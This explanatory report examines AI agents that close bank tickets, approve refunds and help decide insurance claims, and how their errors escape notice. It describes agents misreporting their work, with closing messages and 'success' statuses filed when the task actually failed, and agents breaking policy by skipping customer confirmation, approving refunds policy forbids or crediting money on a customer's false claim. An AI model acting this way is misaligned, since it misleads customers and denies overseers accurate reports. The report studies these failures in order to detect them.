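# AI agents in banking, law, hospitals and insurance claims: what they decide without supervision and which errors go unnoticed

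## What is a deployed AI agent, and how much does it decide alone?

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that takes several steps towards a goal and can use tools to act along the way, for example to look up an account, issue a refund or update a file. Banks, law firms, hospitals and insurers use agents to close support tickets, draft contracts, sort patients' requests and flag or deny claims. In some of these deployments, a decision takes effect for a customer before anyone has examined the case. Such a decision counts as unsupervised even if someone reviews it later. If the decision is wrong, the firm's records can still show a success, and then nobody has a reason to go back to the case.

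Agents are easy to confuse with two more familiar kinds of software, chatbots and predictive algorithms. A plain chatbot answers questions, and a person has to act on the answers. A predictive algorithm scores or forecasts a case, for example how many days of care a patient will need, but doesn't hold a conversation or choose its own next step. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing about banks for the consultancy Deloitte, say an agent differs because it works out its own approach to a goal, connects to tools and data, and operates with little or no supervision.

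Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, counts only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. A support bot that can only look up one order is an agent by Anthropic's definition but probably not by McKinsey's, so adoption figures may disagree because they count different systems.

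### A refund ticket, step by step

In an invented example, a customer writes in her banking app that the bank charged her the $35 overdraft fee twice on the same day, and she asks for one of the fees back. The bank's written policy allows the agent to refund a duplicate fee only after it states the amount and the account and the customer explicitly agrees.

The bank's software first assembles a text for the model, containing the goal (settle the customer's request), the policy, a list of available tools with a description of each, and the customer's message. The model can only produce text, so to act, it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, which names a tool and the values to fill in. Here, it names the transaction search and gives the customer's account number. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search and adds the result, two charges of $35 on 3 March, to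 the end of the text. The model then runs again on the longer text and produces the next step.

Anthropic cites the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the mechanism involves little more than that. On the second pass through the loop, the model writes a message to the customer to confirm that the bank should credit $35 to the account ending in 4417. On the third, after she agrees, it writes a call to the tool that posts credits, and the ledger returns a confirmation number. The model then writes her a closing message that she will see the money within two days, and a last tool call sets the ticket to "resolved". No employee has seen any of these steps, though the model could have escalated the case to a person at any point.

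Mistakes with some of the tools in this story do more harm than mistakes with others. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within a company's rules, separates read-only tools from mutating ones, which change a record. The transaction search is read-only, so the agent can repeat a bad search without harming anyone. The tools that issue the credit and change the status are mutating.

Researchers test agents in much the same set-up. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses tau2-bench, a public collection of test tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated airline or shop customer, reads and writes a database, and must follow a policy document. In many of the tasks the correct response is to refuse, so an agent that grants every request would do badly.

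### Three ways to be wrong and still "resolved"

When the ticket closes, it leaves a closing message, a status in the ticket system (the recorded outcome) and the contents of the databases (the system state). These may not match. The model generates the closing message the same way it generates all its other text, and nothing in the loop compares that message with the ledger unless the bank has built a check.

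Suppose the credit tool returns an error because the ledger is down, and the model writes its closing message anyway. The ticket shows "resolved" and the customer believes her money is coming, but the ledger contains no credit. This is a false success, in which the agent reports that the task is done but the system state shows that it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted 1,879 failed test runs on everyday app tasks in which the agent had filed a status, and in 1,425 of them the status was "success". These figures don't show how often agents fail overall.

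Suppose instead that the agent credits the right amount to the right account, but without asking the customer to confirm. Anyone who checks the ledger will find it in order. This is a corrupt success, meaning that the system state is right but the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer on the way. *CXBench* (2026), a test of agents in regulated customer service, cites a similar case from retail, in which the agent processes a return without explicit confirmation. The customer probably won't mind an unconfirmed credit of $35, but she would mind if the agent moved her savings without asking, or wrongly told her that by taking the refund she gave up her right to complain about the other fee. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 and models from Kimi and Mistral, classed between 27% and 78% of apparent successes on customer-service tasks as corrupt.

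In another version of the ticket, the agent makes no mistake. The duplicate fee had pushed the customer's balance below zero, her rent payment bounced, and her landlord charged her $40. The agent refunds the $35 with her consent and tells her accurately what it did. "Resolved" fairly describes the request she typed, but she is still $40 down, and the bank's ticket system has no field for that loss. This is a measurement gap, because the harm is outside what the firm records and therefore goes unnoticed even when every log entry is true.

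Silent failure is the umbrella term for all of these, and it matters which one a firm is looking for. Comparing closing messages with the ledger will expose a false success. A corrupt success only shows up when someone reads the whole conversation against the policy. For the bounced rent neither check helps, because every line is correct; someone would have to ask the customer, or look at what happened on her account around the time of the fee. Meanwhile all the versions of the ticket count equally towards the resolution rate, the share of cases that the firm logs as solved by the agent. (That rate often includes cases where the customer simply stopped replying.)

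### Where the person stands

Whether anyone at the bank notices a mistake depends on when employees check the agent's work. The bank can require an employee to approve each action, so the $35 is held until a clerk has reviewed the case. It can let the agent act while an employee watches and can step in. Or it can let the agent work alone and have staff review a sample of closed tickets, along with any cases customers complain about.

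If a clerk must approve each action, the agent formally decides nothing unsupervised. In practice, this is true only to the extent that the clerk really examines each case, which is a question with its own body of evidence. Supervision is harder to judge when an employee can intervene but doesn't have to approve each action. A credit posts in about a second, so an employee monitoring forty conversations can stop an agent that is visibly malfunctioning, but most refunds will take effect before she has read the conversations behind them. As volumes grow, she gradually comes to check only a sample, without anyone having decided that she should.

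Banks are under commercial pressure to move away from human approval. Goss and colleagues argue that putting a human at every step of an agent's chain of decisions could cancel the efficiency gains, and they expect banks to move towards "human-on-the-loop" models, in which staff supervise and override. Deloitte advises firms on such projects, so this view is hardly neutral, but the reasoning is sound. If a clerk must study every $35 refund, the bank might as well have the clerk issue it. Goss and colleagues also warn that, under looser supervision, an agent with ambiguous instructions could deny claims too aggressively in order to resolve them as fast as possible. They present this as a possible risk, not as something a bank has reported. If it happened, a dashboard that tracks speed would show an improvement.

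Some evidence suggests that experienced users are more willing to let an agent act without approval. Anthropic examined sessions of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, which by default asks for approval of each action. Newer users switched approval off entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent rather than a loss of oversight, and argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action will add friction without necessarily adding safety.

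That reading is plausible for programmers but applies poorly to a bank. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas Anthropic itself notes that verifying an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. The study also does not consider that the programmer who watches the agent is the person who suffers if the code breaks. In the refund case, the customer bears the loss and is the person most likely to notice that the $35 never arrived, but only the bank's staff can control the agent.

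### What developers report about their own systems

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how firms set up their agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users and gathered 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of those responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot, which Pan and colleagues call deployed.

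Finance and banking was one of the most common fields for deployed agents, at 44% of the 69 systems for which respondents named a field. Technology accounted for 48% and corporate services for 42%, and a system could belong to several fields. Employees were the main users of 52% of systems and outside customers of 40%; the rest served other software. Most of the agents worked within narrow limits. In 68% of systems the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than five. Among the interviewed teams, 16 of 20 set the sequence of tasks in advance. Six gave their agents read-only access, so the agent could propose changes but a person had to make them. For systems used by outside customers, teams described fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

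One of the interviewed teams, which automates insurance paperwork, sets such limits. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. It decides how to complete each part but cannot change the plan. A second language model, called an LLM judge, then grades the output. An expert reviews the cases with low confidence and a random sample of the confident ones. Clinical staff also work with the results, so the agent is far from working alone. Still, because experts check only a sample of the confident answers, confident wrong answers are the errors least likely to reach them.

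Survey respondents reported how many steps the agent can take before it needs input from the "user", defined as whoever uses the system directly. For 40% of systems, that is a customer outside the firm, so the 68% does not quite measure supervision by employees. The refund agent made one tool call before it asked the customer for approval. It would fall in the most tightly limited group, "four or fewer", although it moved money and closed the case without any employee looking. The published totals are not detailed enough to show how many of the 68% are similar cases.

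Pan and colleagues report that 74% of deployed systems rely on human evaluation, the most common method, ahead of LLM judges at 52%. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so the 74% represents 23 people. The survey's category for human methods included expert review, users checking citations, and "red teaming", in which testers try to make the system misbehave. It could therefore include both a firm that attacks its agent for a week before launch and then leaves it alone, and a firm where a clerk approves every refund.

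Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 (75%) used no benchmark, meaning no curated set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions with live users. These methods are reasonable for finding crashes and angry customers but poor for finding silent failures, because a customer who believes the agent's closing message has no reason to complain yet. Pan and colleagues found that in insurance, feedback arrives only through delayed consequences such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

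The sample does not support the claim that roughly two-thirds of business agents have little autonomy. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through their own professional networks and at technical events. They advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit, a meetup and an online course, and on LinkedIn, Discord and X. People who volunteer this way are probably prouder of their systems than average, and firms whose agents have recently made serious errors have little reason to take part. Respondents who had built several systems chose which one to describe, and were invited to pick the one they knew best or the most developed one. All the answers are developers' own accounts, and nobody inspected the systems. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the findings as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

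The survey counts systems rather than decisions, so even a perfect random sample could understate how many decisions agents make without supervision. Of the 35 deployments for which respondents gave a number of users, 43% served hundreds and 26% served between tens of thousands and more than a million a day. A single agent in the larger group may well decide more cases in a morning than all the small ones do in a week. If the large ones are less supervised, an average across systems would understate the share of decisions made without supervision. The interviews also took place when teams were using OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

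### Adoption and autonomy in 2026

Since then agents have spread, at least in large companies. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Chatbots remain much more common. Of all respondents, 47% reported scaling chatbots across the organisation, compared with about two in ten for agents.

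Much of this growth is in internal work rather than customer service. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which summarises the McKinsey results, respondents most often report scaled agents in IT (12%), knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). The survey has few respondents in the sectors this report covers. Tinkoff and colleagues asked 158 people in financial institutions, 52 in health care and 44 in insurance about particular functions, so one person's answer shifts an insurance result by more than two percentage points.

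Deloitte's figure is lower than McKinsey's 40%. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 15% of 501 senior leaders at US companies had reached scaled deployments by spring 2026, while 43% were expanding and 42% were still testing a few agents. Much of the gap is probably due to wording, since Deloitte's 15% had several agents working together in full production, whereas McKinsey required agents in only one function. In a separate Deloitte study of 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, only 21% said their organisation had mature governance for agents.

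None of this shows how much the agents decide alone, since a firm can scale an agent that needs human approval for every decision. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries about this. According to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, a Russian trade-press report, 10% said their organisations let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's approval. A bank that allows this only for its support agent would not be counted in that 10%.

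Anthropic analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could also be higher, because a person may review the result later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, while customer service and finance each made up no more than a few per cent, so these findings are mainly about programming.

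Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared irreversible, but this low share doesn't mean that errors are harmless or get corrected. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The refund agent's closing message would therefore count as irreversible, although its credit would not, and that message causes the harm in the false-success version of the ticket. Even a mistake that a bank could reverse stays in place as long as nobody notices it.

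The available measures of autonomy are moving in different directions. In Claude Code, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the growth was confined to a small number of ambitious sessions. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a decline in surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat. The share of organisations with autonomous agents that already allowed some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Firms rarely change their release rules that fast, and some of the drop may reflect who answered. Both measures cover software work, and a bank can require a person to approve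 every software release while its support agent refunds fees unsupervised.

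## What happens when a bank's agent closes a customer's ticket?

Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, told investors in August that its virtual messaging "handles 86% of conversations end to end" (Commonwealth Bank, 2026). This figure appears to count every chat that no employee took part in, whether or not the customer got what they needed.

The bank has introduced these systems quickly. It began testing Hey CommBank, a chatbot built on a language model, in late 2024, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. A voice bot for phone calls followed in 2025. Companion, a newer feature in the bank's app that the bank calls "agentic", answers customers' questions about their own finances, and half of those questions are about spending and saving. Another agent connects customers to appropriate support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take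 AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. The bank also says it has run a first controlled pilot in which agents help process a business loan from start to finish.

Answering and routing are the safer part of the work. Support agents may also block cards, open disputes and post credits, and there the right action often differs from the one the customer asks for. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built a simulated bank to test agents on such requests. In one of their tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. If the agent simply does as asked, the customer leaves satisfied and the card has the wrong protection. (Customers have also begun to let agents of their own into their accounts, and Wells Fargo and Citi hold the customer responsible for those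 agents' mistakes, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026).)

### What "resolved", "contained" and "deflected" count

Firms use several similar terms to describe the results of support agents. A chat is contained if it ends without a handover to an employee, and the containment rate is the share of all chats the agent began that end this way. A contact is deflected if it would have reached an employee without the agent. Firms can't observe this for a single customer, so they estimate it by comparing call volumes before and after the launch, or they count every contained chat as an avoided call.

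"Resolved" is the strongest of these words, and firms apply it loosely. It can mean that the customer confirmed the problem was solved, that the software closed the ticket after the customer sent nothing for a day or so, or that the agent set the status itself. News reports can also replace a firm's word with a stronger one. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* describes Hey CommBank as "resolving" almost nine in ten conversations by May 2026, but the bank told investors only that its messaging "handles" 86%. That figure could include chats that customers abandoned in frustration, since no employee handled those either.

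An invented example shows how much the number of resolved chats depends on the counting rule. In one week, 1,000 customers open a chat with a bank's agent about a fee. The agent hands 180 of them to an employee, including 80 who ask for a person in their first message. The other 820 chats end with the agent. It resolves the problem in 400 of these. In another 170 the customer gives up, and in 150 the customer leaves the chat and phones the bank within the week. The remaining 100 customers leave satisfied but misinformed, because the agent promised a refund that it never posted or gave them the wrong deadline for disputing the fee.

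| What the bank counts as success | Chats | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No handover, leaving out the 80 who asked for a person at once | 820 of 920 | 89% |
| No handover | 820 of 1,000 | 82% |
| No handover and no call about the same problem within a week | 670 of 1,000 | 67% |
| The customer believes that the agent solved the problem | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| The agent did solve the problem | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

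If the bank treats silence as success, its resolution rate equals its 82% containment rate, which includes everyone who gave up or called back. A survey would lower the figure to 50% if every customer answered honestly. No survey can identify the last 100 customers, because they would all say their problem was resolved.

Deflection can mislead by even more. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 customers would have phoned if the bank had no chat, and the other 300 wrote only because it was easy. Employees now deal with 180 handovers and 150 calls, or 330 contacts instead of 700, so the agent has spared them 370. A bank that counts every contained chat as an avoided call would report 820. These proportions are made up, and a good agent would do better than 40%, but the rows would stay in the same order for any agent whose customers sometimes give up or call back.

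To count callbacks, a bank has to match its phone records with its chat records. Commonwealth Bank may now be able to do this, since Microsoft, its supplier, says it has merged the bank's older voice, messaging and digital systems into a single platform. The 86% figure alone doesn't show whether the bank subtracts customers who phone the next day.

### Customers who needed a person

Some of the 820 chats were missed escalations, meaning that the agent kept a case it should have passed to a person, for example because the customer was distressed or the rules called for human judgement. Each missed escalation raises the containment rate as much as a case that the agent settles properly.

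Bank customers had this problem before banks used agents. In a 2023 review of bank chatbots, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described customers stuck in loops of unhelpful replies, unable to reach a person. It also warned that a chatbot might not recognise that a customer was disputing a transaction, even though a dispute puts legal duties on the bank. Many of those chatbots followed scripts, and current models understand badly worded complaints far better. But a bank can still save money by configuring a capable model to make a person hard to reach.

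Customer reports suggest that support is one of the weaker uses of AI. *People 'Hate' AI Customer Service Chatbots* (Small, 2026) cites a report by the survey company Qualtrics in which nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, four times the rate for AI use in general. The figure isn't specific to banks, and it misses anyone who didn't notice that the chat hadn't helped.

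From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1609 will give companies with revenue above $500 million 15 minutes to put a customer through to an employee or else schedule a return call. Fines run up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law should help customers who know they need a person, but not those who wrongly believe the agent has solved their problem.

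PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. A bank that buys on these terms still pays its employee for an escalated chat but pays the vendor nothing, so it has one less reason to avoid escalation. The vendor has a reason to avoid it, because it earns only when its agent keeps the case. If the vendor also decides what counts as finished, the bank should probably check a sample of those cases itself.

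### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and hand the work to its new voice bot. It said the bot was reducing calls, and press reports put the claimed fall at 2,000 a week. But in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, members who work at the bank report that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

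The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, with another hearing set for the 25th, the bank reversed the redundancies. A spokesperson told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and that because of this error the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the employees and said it was reviewing its internal processes. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

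In its statement, the bank conceded only that it had misjudged how many staff it needed. It didn't withdraw its claim about calls or say that the bot had failed, though people often cite the case as proof that the bot didn't work. The account of rising calls comes from a union that was fighting the cuts. Both accounts could be true. If 2,000 callers a week ended their call with the bot while 3,000 more rang than before, the bank could truthfully report a saving as the queue grew. Some of the extra callers might be the same people, ringing again because the bot hadn't helped. Settling this would require the total number of calls and a count of repeat callers as well as the deflection figure.

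According to the union, employees noticed the problem from the phone queue while the bank was planning as if calls had fallen. Employees can catch such problems only if enough of them are on the phones. By 2026 the bank had fewer people on its chats. Information Age relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that hundreds of chat support jobs had gone at Nutun, a Johannesburg outsourcing company that supplied the bank with contractors.

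The chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May 2026 that some work at the bank "will be done by smaller teams", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. When the bank cut about 120 roles in April, however, the union attributed only six of them to automation, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. The bank replied that its workforce had grown in the previous financial year.

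At the August 2026 briefing, an analyst cited Commonwealth Bank's forecast that gross benefits from AI would double to $400 million in the next financial year, and Comyn said he expected them to exceed what the bank invests. The bank also said at the briefing that it had led its rivals for 44 months in a row on the consumer Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company. That is some evidence that customers are content, since the lead would be hard to keep if the agents were failing most people who use them. But the score covers everything the bank does, from mortgages to the app, so it's a poor way to find a small share of badly handled chats.

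Microsoft says the platform now manages more than two million conversations a month across voice and messaging. The bank's 86% figure covers only messaging, so it can't be applied to the whole total. If half of the conversations were messages, the agents would handle about 860,000 a month without a human, and a 1% error rate would affect about 8,600 of them.

### Klarna's "lower quality"

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was among the loudest advocates of replacing support staff with AI. In 2024 it said that its chatbot, which runs on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 human agents, much faster. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising support, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said Klarna was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

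*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had two new freelance support agents at the time and was piloting an "Uber type of setup" in which workers would choose their own hours. A spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from hiring those freelancers, still wasn't replacing employees who left. Later retellings, in which Klarna fired its support staff, saw the AI fail and hired everyone back, go well beyond this reporting.

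Siemiatkowski gave no measurement, so it's hard to know what had become worse, or by how much. Klarna says customers are as satisfied with its assistant as with human agents. This is also a company's claim about its own product, but it doesn't contradict his remark. An assistant that answers thousands of simple questions about payment dates in seconds will get good ratings, which can hide a much smaller number of badly handled disputes. And if human agents take the hard cases, equal satisfaction doesn't mean equal quality, because their ratings come from harder work.

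Gergely Orosz, a technology writer outside the company, tried the Klarna bot in 2024 and called it "underwhelming". It recited the company's documents exactly and quickly passed him to human support, and he praised it for not making things up. This is only one person's test of an early version. A bot that behaves this way will annoy people and save less money than its owner hoped, but it will rarely leave a customer with a false belief and a closed ticket. A firm that then pushes it to hand fewer chats to humans gives up some of that safety.

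### Errors in the customer's favour

Customers may complain about abandoned chats and missed escalations, but they have no motive to report a refund that company policy doesn't allow. CNBC reported in early 2026 on a customer-service agent that had begun to approve such refunds. The company is anonymous, and neither the agent's logs nor the sums involved are public. This anecdote shows that the error can happen, but it can't support any estimate of how often.

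Even so, over-generous refunds could plausibly go unnoticed. Each one produces a pleased customer, a ticket marked "resolved" and a ledger that matches the agent's closing message. Every measure on a typical support dashboard would improve. The firm would find the error only if it checked refunds against its policy, or if the total grew large enough for the finance department to notice.

Shi and colleagues found a related failure in tests. In one task, the agent correctly opens a dispute over a transaction, and the bank's system shows that the dispute is still under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many of the agents credited the money without checking, although the dispute's status was already in the conversation.

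### How well agents follow a bank's rules

That task comes from τ-Banking, the most direct public test of support agents on banking rules. Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, developed it. It is in the same family as tau2-bench, the airline and shop test. The simulated bank has 698 documents covering product terms, internal procedures and tools. An agent starts with 14 tools and can use 51 others only after finding them in the documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. A language model plays the customer. The grader compares the bank's final database with the correct one, regardless of what the agent claims to have done.

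In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the best result on the 97 tasks, at 25.5%. Shi and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving the agents exactly the documents each task required. The best score rose only to 39.7%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Finding the right rule was therefore less than half of the difficulty. Even when the agents were given the rule, they mostly failed to apply it correctly.

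Some of these failures came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them. Unwarranted assumptions and inefficient searching were more common, accounting for about 23% of the failures. For instance, when asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards.

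Shi and colleagues also ran every task four times, and the best agent succeeded all four times on 13.4% of them. That is poor reliability, but an agent with an independent 25% chance of success on each attempt would succeed four times running on fewer than one task in 200. So the agents can do certain tasks fairly dependably and fail others nearly every time. A bank's agent that mishandles one kind of dispute will probably do so for every customer who brings it, but a reviewer who looks at closed tickets by type has a fair chance of spotting the pattern.

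Scores have since roughly doubled, but the best model listed still fails almost half of the tasks. As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the test, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The comparison with March is rough because Artificial Analysis may have used a different set-up.

The test results don't show that half of a real bank's chats go wrong. The designers made the tasks difficult on purpose, whereas many real customers only want to know when a payment will arrive. Banks can also restrict an agent to a fixed sequence of steps or keep harder requests away from it. On the other hand, the simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, they lack real people's ambiguous wording and range of expertise. The grading also counts corrupt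 successes as passes.

An agent could score about 50% on τ-Banking and still have a containment rate of 86%. If it cancels the wrong card, or credits a dispute that is still under review, it can close the chat without involving an employee, and the bank will count that chat as one the agent handled end to end.

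## Who decides when software flags or denies an insurance claim?

Software mainly acts alone when it approves a claim. In health insurance, a person usually has to sign a denial, and much of the dispute is about how much that person really decides. Customers get a letter when a claim is denied, but they often can't tell whether the decision was wrong or whether a person made it, and most don't contest it.

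### A burst pipe, step by step

In a hypothetical claim, a homeowner uploads photos of her soaked kitchen ceiling and a plumber's invoice for $6,200 to her insurer's app. Software opens a file and sorts the claim by type and likely size. A language model reads the invoice and fills in the cause of the damage. Software then compares that cause with her policy, which covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks. A predictive algorithm scores the claim for fraud. Finally, the insurer pays the claim, denies it, or passes it to an adjuster, the employee who assesses damage.

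Suppose the plumber wrote "no sign of a slow leak" and the model recorded the cause as "slow leak". The coverage check then correctly applies the exclusion for slow leaks, and the refusal letter cites the policy accurately. An adjuster who reads only the summary will find a consistent case and sign. The insurer can truthfully say that a person made the decision, although the mistake happened three steps earlier.

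Health insurers make many of these decisions through prior authorisation, in which they decide before treatment whether they will pay. According to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), insurers told state regulators in August 2025 that they gave about 20% of approvals for complete files within minutes. That leaves little time for anyone to read the file. The insurers hoped to reach 80% in 2027.

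Software can also wrongly refuse to pay for care that a patient has already had, even without AI. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined payment denials in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. Most of the wrongful payment denials came from employees' mistakes, such as overlooking a document, and from systems that the insurer had programmed incorrectly or failed to update.

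For motor and home insurance, Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) lists State Farm, Allstate, Progressive, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and USAA as users of AI in underwriting and claims. Across the industry, it describes software that estimates damage, sorts claims and speeds up document review. "AI" could mean an agent or a much older scoring model, so the list doesn't establish that an agent closes claims. Lawyers from Hunton Andrews Kurth write in the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) that insurers increasingly use AI to evaluate or even deny claims without human review. They give no example from property insurance, and their article advises policyholders on how to litigate. The AI agent for insurance that Pan and colleagues describe handles medical paperwork, not property claims.

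### What health insurers told their regulators

The best adoption figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together US state regulators. Sixteen states surveyed large health insurers in late 2024, and 84% of the 93 companies that answered said they used AI or machine learning, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*.

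The companies were much readier to automate approvals than denials. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that, of 76 companies selling individual medical cover, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior-authorisation requests for approval, and nine (12%) were doing so for denial. The NAIC's own summary overstates the second figure by saying that 12% "use" AI for denying.

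A tool that can only approve still affects who gets refused. If it immediately approves 70 of 100 requests, the other 30 go to a reviewer who may know that the software did not approve them. If the reviewer refuses some of those, the insurer could still truthfully answer "no" to the survey's question about AI denials.

The survey provides little information about agents. Its definition of AI includes generalised linear models, a standard statistical method that insurers used long before ChatGPT. The survey results are also hard to compare across lines of business. The often-quoted figures of 88% for motor insurers, 70% for home insurers and 58% for life insurers include companies that were only planning or exploring the use of AI. The matching figure for health insurers is 92%, not 84%. Even these figures aren't fully comparable, because the motor and home surveys excluded generalised linear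 models, and *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) had already reported the motor result by March 2023.

In Humphreys' breakdown by type of work, prior authorisation had the lowest share in production, at 29%, compared with 62% for deciding claims and 70% for detecting fraud.

### What a fraud flag does

Of the 76 companies, 38 reported using, planning or exploring AI that picks out possibly fraudulent claims and refers them for investigation. When asked about automatic decisions on claims that do not look fraudulent, 29 companies said yes. Software can therefore decide a claim with a low fraud score without an employee, but someone has to look at a claim with a high score.

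Flagging a claim can do similar damage to denying it, and because fraud is rare, most flagged customers may be honest. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. An algorithm catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest claims, or 495. Of the 575 flagged claims, 86% are honest. If investigators have time to review every flagged claim, most of the honest customers will only wait longer. If a customer gets tired of sending documents and withdraws her claim, the insurer saves money and may well count the withdrawal as prevented fraud.

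### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known disputes about software and denied care concern predictive algorithms rather than AI agents. The most prominent, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023 in a Minnesota federal court. It concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which compares a patient with about six million others to forecast how many days of care the patient is likely to need.

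Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer let the nH Predict algorithm cut off care without human review. UnitedHealth has said the suit has no merit and that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but does not make coverage decisions.

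naviHealth's internal documents reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a single patient with a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could let one patient stay longer, but another would have to leave early to make up for it. Under such a target, UnitedHealth could be right that employees make the decisions, and the plaintiffs could be right that the forecast largely determines them.

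Headlines about an algorithm with a "90% error rate" come from the complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The other 9,980 would go unchallenged, so these figures can't establish a 90% error rate for all denials.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the breach-of-contract claims go ahead. They allege that UnitedHealth broke its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ruled on seven categories of documents that UnitedHealth had refused to hand over. According to the National Law Review article, the court fully granted the requests about the development and use of nH Predict and about oversight of AI. The plaintiffs may now find out how the tool works and "whether it was designed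 to supplant physician decision-making". The court partly granted three other requests, which covered training materials and documents about government investigations, among other things.

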